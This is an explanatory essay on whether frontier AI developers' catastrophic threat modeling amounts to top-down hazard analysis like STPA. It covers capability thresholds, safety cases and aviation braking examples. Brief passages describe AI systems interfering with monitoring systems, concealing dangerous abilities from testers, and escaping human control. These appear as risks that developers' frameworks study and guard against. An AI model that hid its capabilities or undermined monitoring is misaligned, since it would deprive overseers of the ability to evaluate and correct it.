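# Is Catastrophic Threat Modeling a Form of Top-Down Hazard Analysis?

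## What are threat modeling and hazard analysis, and why compare them?

Hazard analysis is a branch of safety engineering in which engineers work out how a system could cause harm before it does, so that they can remove or control the causes. Aviation, nuclear power, the chemical industry, railways and car manufacturing all rely on it. Threat modeling comes from computer security and national security, where analysts describe who might attack, how, and with what result. Developers of the most capable AI models have adapted it to decide which dangers to test their models for. Analysts use both to describe how a disaster could happen and to help decide whether a system is safe enough to use. People disagree about whether threat modeling can serve the same purpose as hazard analysis does in the older industries.

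### Losses, hazards and hazard analysis

A loss is an outcome that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Deaths are the clearest example, but property damage, pollution or a failed mission may also count. One hazard analysis method, STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), starts from losses. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) studies whether AI developers should adopt the method. The paper explains that analysts state losses at a high level, without mentioning components or causes. An analyst would therefore write "people die" rather than "the brakes fail and people die", which includes part of the explanation.

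The word "hazard" has two meanings in the field. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst environmental conditions. For example, two aircraft closer together than the minimum distance are in a hazardous state even if they never collide, because in bad enough conditions they would.

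Hazard analysis is any method for finding how a system could come to cause harm. Leveson (2013), the engineer who developed STPA, wrote that all such methods aim to identify the scenarios that lead to hazards, and through them to losses, so that engineers can eliminate or control them. The methods differ in where they begin. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a tank that corrodes and weakens after moisture gets in, then bursts under pressure, injuring someone with the fragments. An analyst working top-down would start from the injury and ask what could have caused it. Top-down analysis moves from the unwanted outcome, or from the system as a whole, toward causes and parts. An analyst working bottom-up would start from the moisture and ask what could follow. Bottom-up analysis moves from a part, a failure or an attacker toward the outcome.

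Both directions have long-established methods. A fault tree puts one unwanted event, such as the burst tank, at the top of a diagram and breaks it into combinations of causes joined by AND and OR gates. An event tree starts with a single initiating event, such as a leak, and branches forward through what may happen next. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each component of a system could fail and with what effect. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines what would follow if part of a process departed from its design, for instance if a pipe carried too much fluid or none, so its unit of analysis is a deviation rather than a failure, as in the other methods. A hazard analysis can therefore be bottom-up, so the claim that one is top-down needs its own support.

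STPA is the newest of these methods. Leveson and Thomas argue that the older ones assume accidents come from failed components or chains of failure events, an assumption that suited electromechanical machinery but fits software poorly. In one of their examples, the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced a false signal as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as touchdown and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. No component had failed. Engineers knew the legs would behave this way, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. STPA therefore treats accidents as failures of control, and works down from losses to the commands and feedback that should have prevented them. Leveson and Thomas advocate STPA, so they describe the older methods as critics.

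### Threat models and frontier safety frameworks

A threat model, as AI developers use the term, describes how a catastrophe could happen through an AI model, including who or what causes it, the steps involved, and how the model helps. In one example, a person of modest skill develops a known chemical weapon with a model's assistance. Developers also write threat models in which the AI system itself acts against human intentions.

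Catastrophic threat modeling means building threat models for catastrophic outcomes and using them to work out which capabilities to test for. There is no settled threshold for how large a catastrophe has to be. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) cites the British government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) refers to tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

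The results go into a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on severe risks. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies had followed by June 2025. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, at that time included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Every member's framework covers at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

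Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the framework requires more assessment or stronger safeguards. Meta's framework, for example, treats "PhD level proficiency in biology" as a capability that could be essential to a scenario in which someone develops a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) defines capability thresholds as marking capabilities that are relevant to a threat scenario and may pose an unacceptable risk without effective mitigation. Developers favour these thresholds partly because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. However, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that a capability is only an indirect proxy for risk.

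This arrangement depends heavily on the threat models, because their scenarios justify the thresholds and the thresholds justify the tests. If nobody has written a scenario for some danger, the framework has no threshold for it, and a developer can pass every test without having looked for that danger.

### The borrowed safety case

The comparison with hazard analysis arises from a borrowed idea, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally asked companies to follow specific design rules, but a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that following rules did not push companies to assess their systems comprehensively. Safety cases made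 companies responsible for that assessment by requiring them to argue that their systems were safe and to show why the evidence was enough.

In 2024 AI researchers proposed that developers write safety cases for their models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their frameworks, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute set out a research agenda on them. Buhl and colleagues expected the first safety cases to rest on an "inability argument" that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even if it or its users try. In their sketch, they break the claim "this system does not pose unacceptable risk" into a set of capability limits and use evaluations as evidence that the model stays below each one.

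They add that the safety case must justify the developer's framework as well as show that the developer followed it, and must explain why a model below the thresholds is safe to deploy. They list threat modeling among the techniques that could support the choice of thresholds, along with expert elicitation, public input, forecasting and studies of how much a model helps people at a task. They call these techniques "relatively early-stage".

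In the industries where the safety case originated, hazard analysis comes before the safety argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper from the field of safety assurance, describes the usual order of work. Engineers first define the system and its context and identify hazards or hazardous events. They then assess the risks, control and monitor them, decide with regulators and others how much remaining risk to tolerate, and record all of this. The safety case draws on that record, and engineers keep it up to date from early development until the system goes out of service. Without this work, a safety case can become "paper safety", the field's term for a document used to approve a decision without scrutiny.

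Proponents of AI safety cases appeal to the technique's record in safety-critical industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The three authors argue that this record supports using safety cases for AI only if developers also adopt the methods behind them. In their view, developers who adopt only the name and the general idea cannot rely on that record, and would do better to describe what they are doing as presenting evidence at deployment.

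An inability argument in a safety case can be no more complete than its list of dangers. Suppose a safety case lists three routes to catastrophe and gives excellent evidence that a model cannot help anyone along any of them. The conclusion that the model is safe follows only if there is no fourth route that matters. If there is one, the other claims can all be true and the conclusion still false, and better testing of the three listed routes will not reveal the error.

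It is also unclear how useful the borrowed methods are. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. They also cite critics who think safety cases give a false sense of assurance. A good safety case requires a sound list of dangers, but that list alone is not enough.

### Where the parties stand

The Frontier Model Forum describes threat modeling as a process for "systematically anticipating and identifying" how various actors might use frontier AI to cause harm. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) presents threat modeling as an iterative process that underpins model testing, usually in consultation with domain experts. For cyberattacks, the Forum asks companies in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) to set out clear kill chains (the steps of an attack in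 order) and to update their threat models regularly as attackers and defenders change.

The Frontier Model Forum also has reasons for not simply copying nuclear power or aviation. Frontier models are not limited to one defined use, as a reactor is. Their developers have to anticipate systems that do not exist yet, whereas engineers in established industries can often estimate risk from the past failure rates of components. AI developers also worry a great deal about people who intend harm, while aviation safety deals mainly with unintended failures. For risks that have not yet appeared, the Forum says, frameworks rely more heavily on threat modeling and expert consultation to assess possible hazards and threats. This comes close to treating threat modeling as a hazard analysis, although the Forum does not put it that way.

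Mylius examined the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. He found references to expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no detailed description of a structured method for identifying and analysing hazards. He argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain that the analysis hasn't missed a significant risk. Campos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue more broadly that current approaches in AI often lack the systematic rigour of other high-risk industries.

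Mylius's finding concerns what the companies describe in documents from 2024 and 2025, and a company may do more in private than it publishes. The disagreement with the Forum is also partly about what "systematic" means. An exercise can be systematic in the sense that experts plan it, repeat it and follow a common outline, but still lack what Mylius is asking for, which is a procedure that lets an outsider check that nothing was left out.

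Feakins and colleagues suggest that what AI researchers call a threat model appears to be analogous to what ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls a "hazardous event", meaning an event that can cause harm. If they are right, a single threat model corresponds to one entry in the list that a hazard analysis produces, and we learn little from the analogy about how the list was produced. Mylius gives threat modeling a similar role, saying it can generate the hazards that an STPA then analyzes.

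Buhl and colleagues caution against expecting a complete list of risk scenarios. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that assessing every scenario individually is, they write, "virtually impossible". Developers might have to argue for safety in narrower settings, or risk assessment might improve enough to support arguments about broad ones.

In these four works, the Forum, Mylius, Feakins and colleagues, and Buhl and colleagues argue about rigour, terminology, and what a safety case needs. None of them explicitly asks whether catastrophic threat modeling is a form of top-down hazard analysis, but the question connects their arguments. Answering it requires comparing the two procedures in some detail.

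### Four points of comparison

STPA suits the comparison because, like threat modeling, it starts with the outcome people want to prevent. If threat modeling is any kind of top-down hazard analysis, it should resemble STPA most closely. The two methods could match or differ on four points.

The obvious difference is the direction of analysis. STPA starts from losses, whereas the Frontier Model Forum lets analysts start from either a catastrophe or a model's capabilities and recommends combining the two approaches.

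The control structure is STPA's model of who or what controls what, and through which commands and feedback. For an AI company, it might include the filters on a model's inputs, the staff who review suspicious activity, and the managers who can order a shutdown. A threat model could fully describe the route to the catastrophe without mentioning any of them.

The safety case depends most on the completeness of the analysis. A completeness check shows whether the analysis has skipped something it should have considered. In STPA, the analyst answers a fixed set of questions about every command in the control structure, so an unanswered question shows up as a gap. This checks the analysis against the model of the system, so it would not catch a controller missing from the model.

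Finally, traceability means recording links between each safeguard and the hazard and loss it addresses, so that a reader can follow them in either direction. Mylius values these links most when something changes. If a safeguard stops working or an incident disproves an assumption, the links show which parts of the safety case need rewriting.

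## How do AI developers work back from a catastrophe to a model capability?

AI developers use different names for the steps in their threat modeling, but the main steps are similar. They choose a domain of severe harm, name an actor and an outcome, and break the path to that outcome into tasks. They then look for the task where the actor is stuck and a model could help, set a capability threshold based on that help, build tests for the threshold and attach safeguards to it. This shared outline comes from the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report on risk taxonomy and thresholds, which surveys its members' practice. Meta and OpenAI have published more detail about some of the steps.

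The Forum recommends combining two starting points, so analysts do not always take the steps in this order. They may start from a catastrophe, such as the use of a biological weapon or a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and examine how AI might enable it. They may also start from the model and project how people might misuse its capabilities or how it might cause harm by accident.

### From a domain of harm to a threat scenario

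Developers first identify candidate risks through preliminary investigations and consultations with experts. They then need criteria for deciding which of these risks belong in a frontier safety framework. The Forum looks for risks that a frontier model would raise above the level of existing tools such as search engines, that could cause severe, large-scale harm, that have a credible path to that harm, and that could be immediate or irreversible. An unlikely risk can still have a credible path to harm.

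The companies' own criteria are stricter in one respect. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) covers an outcome only if analysts can identify a causal path to it and write at least one scenario along that path that Meta can simulate. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that it could not happen at the same scale, at the same cost or through the same kind of actor without general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which drew partly on Meta's earlier criteria, adds the condition that evaluations can measure capabilities that closely track the harm. Capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet every criterion go on a separate research list, which includes helping someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon.

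These conditions make a framework workable, since a company cannot enforce a threshold it cannot measure. They also mean that even a severe danger can stay off the main list because nobody yet knows how to test for it.

After choosing a domain, analysts narrow it to particular actors and outcomes. The Forum's examples are low- and moderate-skilled actors developing known chemical weapons, and high-skilled actors developing novel biological ones. The actor's skill matters because a trained chemist may learn nothing from a model's explanation that a beginner needs. Scenarios about autonomous behaviour may have no human attacker, in which case analysts have to describe what the AI system itself does.

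The next job is to find out what the actor would have to do. The Forum lists several tools for this:

- surveys and consultations, which gather knowledge from specialists in the domain;
- workshops that bring AI researchers together with experts in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity;
- forecasting studies, which project when capabilities will arrive and what effects they might have;
- tabletop exercises, in which participants play through how a risk might unfold;
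- historical analysis of comparable technologies and their effects.

Developers do some of this work themselves, commission some of it, and take some from academic and independent researchers. The work produces a threat scenario that specifies the tasks on the path to the catastrophe, the model capabilities an adversary would exploit, and the other tools the adversary would need. Outsiders usually see very little of the detail. Meta, for example, publishes each scenario in a sentence or a short paragraph and withholds the full steps and tasks while it works out how to balance transparency against security.

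Once analysts have a list of tasks, they can ask which one stops the actor today. Suppose a small group has money and a motive but lacks the expertise to complete the laboratory work. A model that can supply that expertise removes the obstacle, but even a very knowledgeable model changes little if the group lacks something that a model cannot supply. Developers use "uplift" to mean the help a model gives beyond what the actor could manage without it.

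In the first version of its framework, Meta (2025) explained why testing one task can be enough. The full path to a catastrophe is long and involves many things besides the model, so Meta wrote scenarios that each covered an essential part of the path. If a model could not uniquely enable that part, Meta concluded that the part remained a barrier and nobody could use the model to reach the catastrophe. If the model could enable it, Meta would run another threat modeling exercise to look for further barriers along the same path.

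This saves a lot of testing, but it works only if the chosen part is essential. An actor who can reach the same outcome another way does not need to get past that barrier. The analysts therefore have to know the alternatives as well as the path they have written down, and Meta's argument depends on the quality of the workshops and consultations behind it.

### From a scenario to a threshold, a test and a safeguard

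A capability threshold restates the scenario as a claim about what a model can do, and it can keep much of the scenario's detail. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives "novices" meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and measures the help against what that person could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The harm OpenAI lists alongside this threshold is a significant rise in the likelihood and frequency of attacks by non-state actors. A model can reach the "Critical" threshold in the same domain by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, which OpenAI associates with millions of deaths.

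The choice of baseline has a large effect on the result. A developer can compare each new model with the world at one date, which is a fixed baseline, or with whatever is available now, including other companies' models, which is a marginal baseline. The Forum sees problems with both. A developer that keeps to a fixed baseline may fall behind less careful competitors, and the baseline ignores changes in the world that are unrelated to AI. Marginal baselines allow "risk creep", in which a series of models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a lot.

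Some companies mix the two. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the 2021 baseline, but the Forum reports that OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparable model without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared their models with currently available tools in the frameworks the Forum surveyed.

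Developers also have to decide how much help is too much, and here the derivation from the catastrophe is weakest. Published thresholds mark the line with words such as "meaningful" and "substantially". Meta acknowledged in 2025 that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to provide definitive quantitative measures of uplift, so senior decision-makers approved the final assessment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25% on the criteria for risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may have worked out a tolerance that it has not published. Without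 a published tolerance, readers can see which scenario a threshold belongs to but not why it is set at that level of capability rather than a lower one.

Meta then watches how a model performs on the enabling capabilities from its scenarios and studies the model more closely if it does well, rather than running a fixed set of tests on every model. For instance, once a model codes well enough, Meta would typically test whether it poses a cybersecurity risk. The closer study can include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful results from the model, and uplift studies, which measure how much the model helps people with a task. Meta usually tests a version without safeguards and gives it the tools it would have in the proposed deployment, to estimate the upper limit of the risk. OpenAI releases models often, so it relies on evaluations that it can repeat quickly and checks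 them from time to time with deeper ones.

If the results show that a model has reached the capability threshold, the company then decides whether it may release the model or continue training it once safeguards are in place. The Forum calls the threshold for this second decision the "acceptable development or deployment threshold". Developers base the decision on the model's capabilities, how well they expect the safeguards to work, and how resilient society is to the harm. OpenAI lists the required safeguards next to each capability threshold, and Meta ties its security measures and release conditions to three risk levels.

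### Meta's outcomes-led approach

In its 2025 framework, Meta wrote that it first identified the catastrophic outcomes it had to prevent and then mapped the causal pathways that could produce them. It argued that thresholds built this way would last longer because capabilities change with the technology, while the outcomes people want to avoid stay much the same. Meta also wanted to avoid treating a model as dangerous merely because it had a particular capability.

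In April 2026 Meta replaced that version with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as a "significantly updated and more rigorous version" of the original. The company kept the outcomes-led approach and described it in four stages: catastrophic outcomes, threat scenarios, the risk factors that could make each scenario happen, and evaluations. One of its chemical and biological outcomes is the spread of known medium-impact weapons to actors of low or moderate skill. In one scenario for that outcome, small cells gain enough scientific ability to succeed at complex laboratory workflows. The enabling capabilities include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant specialty, and skill at explaining technical material to people without training.

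Meta has changed how it works back from an outcome to a capability. In 2025 it mainly asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. In 2026 it first asks whether the model could "substantially contribute" to one, which can be true even if the model is only one of several sources of help. It also considers the model's propensities, meaning what the model tends to do, in addition to its capabilities.

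Meta also rewrote its cyber outcomes. The first used to be the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, which describes what an attacker can do but not who is harmed. The 2026 version refers to attacks that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, so the analysis now begins closer to the harm. The chemical and biological outcomes still stop a step before the harm, at the spread or development of weapons.

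Meta also added loss of control to its 2026 framework, defining it as humans no longer being able to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system with potential for significant real-world impact, and having no feasible way to regain that ability. In this domain Meta works back from two "outcomes" rather than from a catastrophe: losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. It chose this approach because it judged that many of the possible harms may not be reasonably foreseeable, and that many of the routes to them involve the failure of the same few control mechanisms. Meta derives capabilities such as recognising a monitoring system and interfering with it from the second outcome. It assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if an AI system stopped performing as intended.

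### OpenAI's capability categories

OpenAI organises its framework by capability. The April 2025 version has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each category, OpenAI maintains a threat model that identifies specific risks of severe harm and sets the thresholds. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves each threat model. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework starts with capabilities, but OpenAI tracks a capability only if a plausible threat model connects it to harm on that scale. In practice, this is close to the combination of starting points that the Forum recommends.

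The link between capability and catastrophe is clearest in biology, where the threshold specifies a person, a task and a resulting danger. It is much looser in self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold there if it has the same effect, relative to 2024, as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The risk is that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, so OpenAI needs to have made progress on safety and security by then. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI is concerned that new capabilities could arrive too quickly for its oversight to keep up, and that humans might lose control of the system. It does not describe how this could lead to thousands of deaths. Like Meta, OpenAI writes detailed scenarios for human attackers and more general ones for AI systems.

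The 2025 framework stayed in use through 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on compliance with Californian and European law. The two documents overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

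This result supports the practice of writing thresholds in advance. OpenAI had described the capability about seventeen months before it announced that a model had it, and the description was specific enough to apply to that model. Events that same summer also showed the limits of the practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the evidence about Astra and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as reasons to tighten monitoring and isolation throughout training. OpenAI concluded that it needed a broader approach that builds on the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

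### Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025

The Forum's survey describes Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks as of mid-2025, and is best read as history. Google called its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and Anthropic called its "Capability Thresholds". Anthropic compared the risk a model posed before safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline, then applied a default set of safeguards that it expected to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Google wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It could also adjust the security level for a model if its capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of widely available models and those models had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

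The Forum reports these labels, baselines and conditions but does not describe the scenarios behind either company's thresholds. Mylius found that the companies' frameworks mention workshops and forecasting, and the Forum also lists both as tools.

### Why developers rely on imagined scenarios

The most common reason for the practice is that there is no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. Older industries improved their safety gradually by studying accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI companies can do the same, because some harms could be irreversible or global and capabilities may improve faster than safeguards. They add that an advanced model might conceal dangerous abilities from its testers, and that competition may push companies to prioritize speed over safety. The missing record also explains why few risk estimates are numerical. The Forum describes AI risk estimates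 as mostly qualitative and says the numbers that do exist often come from expert opinion.

A lack of accidents is a good reason to imagine them, but a weaker reason to do so without a fixed procedure, since hazard analysis in other industries also aims to find causes of harm before any occurs.

Adversaries are another reason. Unlike a failing component, an attacker deliberately looks for the weakest point and may change plans after a setback. Analysts therefore need to consider what particular people want, what they can already do, and what they would ask a model for. Threat modeling already dealt with these questions in security, where it originated.

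Many dangerous abilities are also useful. The biological knowledge that helps a researcher develop a drug could help someone else make a weapon, so a developer that restricted every model with strong biology skills would lose much of the benefit. A scenario lets the developer ask more narrowly who could do what with the skill. The developer can also use the scenario to target safeguards at the harmful use while leaving the model's other abilities available.

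Finally, developers have to plan for abilities that no model has yet. A threshold lets them agree in advance on what they will do if an ability appears. The Forum argues that this avoids both spending on safeguards too early and introducing them too late. Someone still has to guess which abilities to prepare for, and Meta notes that experts disagree considerably about how and when AI capabilities will develop.

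Developers are starting to supplement guesswork with experience. Meta's 2026 framework lists serious incidents and near misses among its sources for new threat scenarios, and OpenAI has changed how it isolates and monitors models in training since the Hugging Face incident.

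## How does STPA work from a loss to a safety requirement?

STPA also starts with an outcome people want to prevent, but its analysts model the system's controls before they write any scenarios. This order follows from the method's explanation of why accidents happen.

### Accidents as failures of control

Most older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. Engineers try to break the chain by strengthening parts, adding spares, or putting a barrier between events, such as a coating that keeps moisture away from the metal of a pressure tank. If parts fail randomly at known rates, engineers can also combine those rates into a probability for the whole chain. Leveson and Thomas object that software and people do not fail randomly.

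A system can also cause harm when nothing in it has failed. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes were still reliable, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking poison into the neighbourhood.

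Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the accident model behind STPA. In STAMP, safety depends on keeping a system's behaviour within certain limits, which Leveson calls safety constraints. A loss occurs when the system's controls do not enforce one of these constraints. The controls may be physical devices, software, maintenance procedures, managers or laws. Causes therefore include broken parts, but also flawed designs in which every part works as its designers intended.

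*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) illustrates this with the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming the reactors with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets and produced gas. When the liquid level in a connected vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare, the plant's exhaust system, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. All the physical protections had worked as designed until the vessels burst.

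The constraint in this case was that reactor pressure must stay below a certain level, and Leveson looks for why nothing enforced it. Everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once supported that belief, but the catalyst's composition had changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The automatic process control gave operators little help during a restart. Operators also had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, so they thought the reactor was heating too slowly and added more heat.

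Leveson herself describes Moerdijk as a chain of events before she explains it. She disagrees with the older methods about what to look for next. An analyst looking for broken parts would find none until the end of the chain, while one looking for missing controls would find the untested catalyst, the shortage of temperature sensors, and the restart instructions written by inexperienced operators. But Leveson was working backwards from a known accident, so the case shows that STAMP can explain such an explosion, but not that an analyst would have foreseen it.

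Analysts describe control with feedback loops. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation, issues commands, or control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback about the result. It chooses commands using a process model, its picture of the current state of the process. This may be a mental model in a person or a few stored variables in software. A controller can follow its rules perfectly and still issue a dangerous command if its process model is wrong. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators relied on a signal that showed only whether a valve had power, not whether it had moved.

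### From losses to constraints

STPA has four steps, and the first is to define the purpose of the analysis, starting with the losses. Stakeholders choose the losses, although regulators or customers may have already chosen them. In Leveson and Thomas's aircraft example, loss L-1 is "loss of life or injury to people".

Analysts then draw the system's boundary, usually around the parts its designers can control, and look for hazards inside it. STPA separates hazards from losses because losses can also depend on conditions outside that boundary. Engineers at a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind or the location of a nearby city. The release is therefore the hazard, and any resulting deaths are the loss.

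Leveson and Thomas say that a hazard must describe a state of the whole system and be something the designers want to prevent. "Brake failure" does not qualify because it is only one possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who starts from it may overlook the others. "Aircraft in flight" could precede a crash, but it is not a hazard because aircraft have to fly. They recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, because reviewers find it harder to notice what is missing from a long, detailed list.

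One hazard in the example is H-4, "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground". Analysts write the codes of the related losses in brackets after it. For H-4, these are L-1 and the codes for damage to the aircraft and loss of customer satisfaction.

The analyst turns a hazard into a safety constraint by inverting the unsafe condition. For instance, hazard H-1 is that aircraft violate the minimum separation standards, so constraint SC-1 is that aircraft must satisfy them. Each constraint is linked to its hazard. Analysts can also write constraints on what must happen if a hazard occurs. SC-3 requires a way to detect when aircraft come too close and prevent a collision. It does not mention a collision avoidance system, because naming a solution this early could rule out a better one.

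H-4 is too broad to guide the design of a brake, so analysts can divide it into sub-hazards based on what someone has to control to prevent it. On the ground, these are the aircraft's deceleration, acceleration and steering. Sub-hazard H-4.1 is insufficient deceleration on landing, after a rejected takeoff, or while taxiing. Inverting it gives SC-6.1, which requires the aircraft to slow down within a set number of seconds of landing or rejecting a takeoff, and at no less than a set rate. Leveson and Thomas leave both numbers "TBD" (to be determined). Engineers get the form of the requirement from STPA, but they need other calculations to fill in the values.

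### Modelling the controls

The second step is to draw the control structure as a set of feedback loops. Controllers with more authority go nearer the top, commands run down, and feedback runs up.

A small version for braking has three levels: the flight crew at the top, the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU) in the middle, and the wheel brakes at the bottom. The BSCU is a computer with an automatic braking function called Autobrake. The crew can arm Autobrake before landing, switch off the BSCU, or brake manually, and the BSCU can send a Brake command to the wheel brakes. The BSCU receives the wheel speed and a signal that the wheels are carrying weight, and the crew receives reports of faults in the BSCU.

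Analysts can work out much of this structure before anyone has designed the system. They give each controller responsibilities that together satisfy the constraints. For example, responsibility R-4, which links back to SC-6.1, requires the BSCU to engage the brakes automatically on landing or after a rejected takeoff. To do this, the BSCU needs a process model that includes whether the aircraft has landed, and feedback, such as weight on the wheels, to keep that entry correct. Working through each responsibility this way can expose a controller that has to make a decision without the information it needs.

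A line on the diagram means that one controller can send a command to another, but the other may not obey it. Pilots, for example, sometimes have good reason to disregard an instruction from air traffic control. The control structure also leaves out most physical relationships, so it would not normally show a fire spreading from one component to its neighbour.

### Testing a command for danger

In the third step, analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are those that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Context matters because braking is necessary during a landing but can be disastrous during a takeoff. For each command, analysts ask what would happen if the controller did not give it, gave it, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied it for too long or too short a time. Leveson and Thomas claim that these four types are provably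 complete.

The results for Autobrake's Brake command include the following:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Constraint on Autobrake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: Autobrake does not brake during the landing roll when the BSCU is armed | H-4.1 | C-1: must brake during the landing roll when the BSCU is armed |
| Given | UCA-2: Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff | H-4.3, H-4.6 | C-2: must not brake during a normal takeoff |
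| Mistimed | UCA-3: Autobrake brakes too late after touchdown | H-4.1 | C-3: must brake within a set time after touchdown |
| Wrong duration | UCA-4: Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | H-4.1 | C-4: must keep braking until the aircraft reaches taxi speed |

H-4.3 is deceleration after the point in a takeoff where stopping becomes more dangerous than continuing, and H-4.6 is insufficient acceleration during takeoff. The constraints in the last column are again inversions, this time of the unsafe control actions.

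One type of unsafe control action can produce several entries. Autobrake could brake at the right moment but too weakly (UCA-5), or unevenly, so that the aircraft turns (UCA-6). Analysts treat people the same way. If the crew does not switch off the BSCU when the braking system behaves abnormally, that is also an unsafe control action.

Leveson and Thomas keep UCA-1 in the table even though the crew can still brake manually. The manual backup might not work when it is needed, and in any case nobody would deliberately design an automatic brake that failed to brake just because a backup existed.

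These constraints are quite different from traditional safety requirements. In *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson quotes a traditional one that limits accidental braking of all the wheels late in a takeoff to fewer than five occurrences per billion flights. C-2 also deals with accidental braking but has no number. A programmer can act on C-2 directly, whereas a failure rate gives little guidance on what the software should do. But C-2 does not help a manager or regulator judge how much risk remains after the engineers have done their best.

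### Finding out why it would happen

By this stage the analyst knows what Autobrake must and must not do, but not what could make it go wrong. In the fourth step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which describe the causal factors that can lead to unsafe control actions and to hazards. A scenario may explain why a controller would issue an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one, or why a correct command would not have its intended effect.

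The analyst works backward from an unsafe control action to find what could have caused it. The controller may have broken down or lost power, its rules for choosing commands may be wrong, another controller may have sent it an unsafe instruction, or its process model may not match reality. If the process model is wrong, the analyst also asks how it became wrong.

In UCA-1, Autobrake does not brake during the landing roll. This can happen when the aircraft has touched down but the BSCU's process model still shows it in the air, because the BSCU has not received a touchdown signal. The signal may be missing because the wheels are sliding over water on a wet runway and turning too slowly. In a crosswind, the sensors may give conflicting indications of whether the aircraft is on the ground. A filter may also delay the wheel speed reading, or a sensor may have failed. Only the sensor failure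 is a component failure. In each case, the aircraft slows down too little, which is H-4.1.

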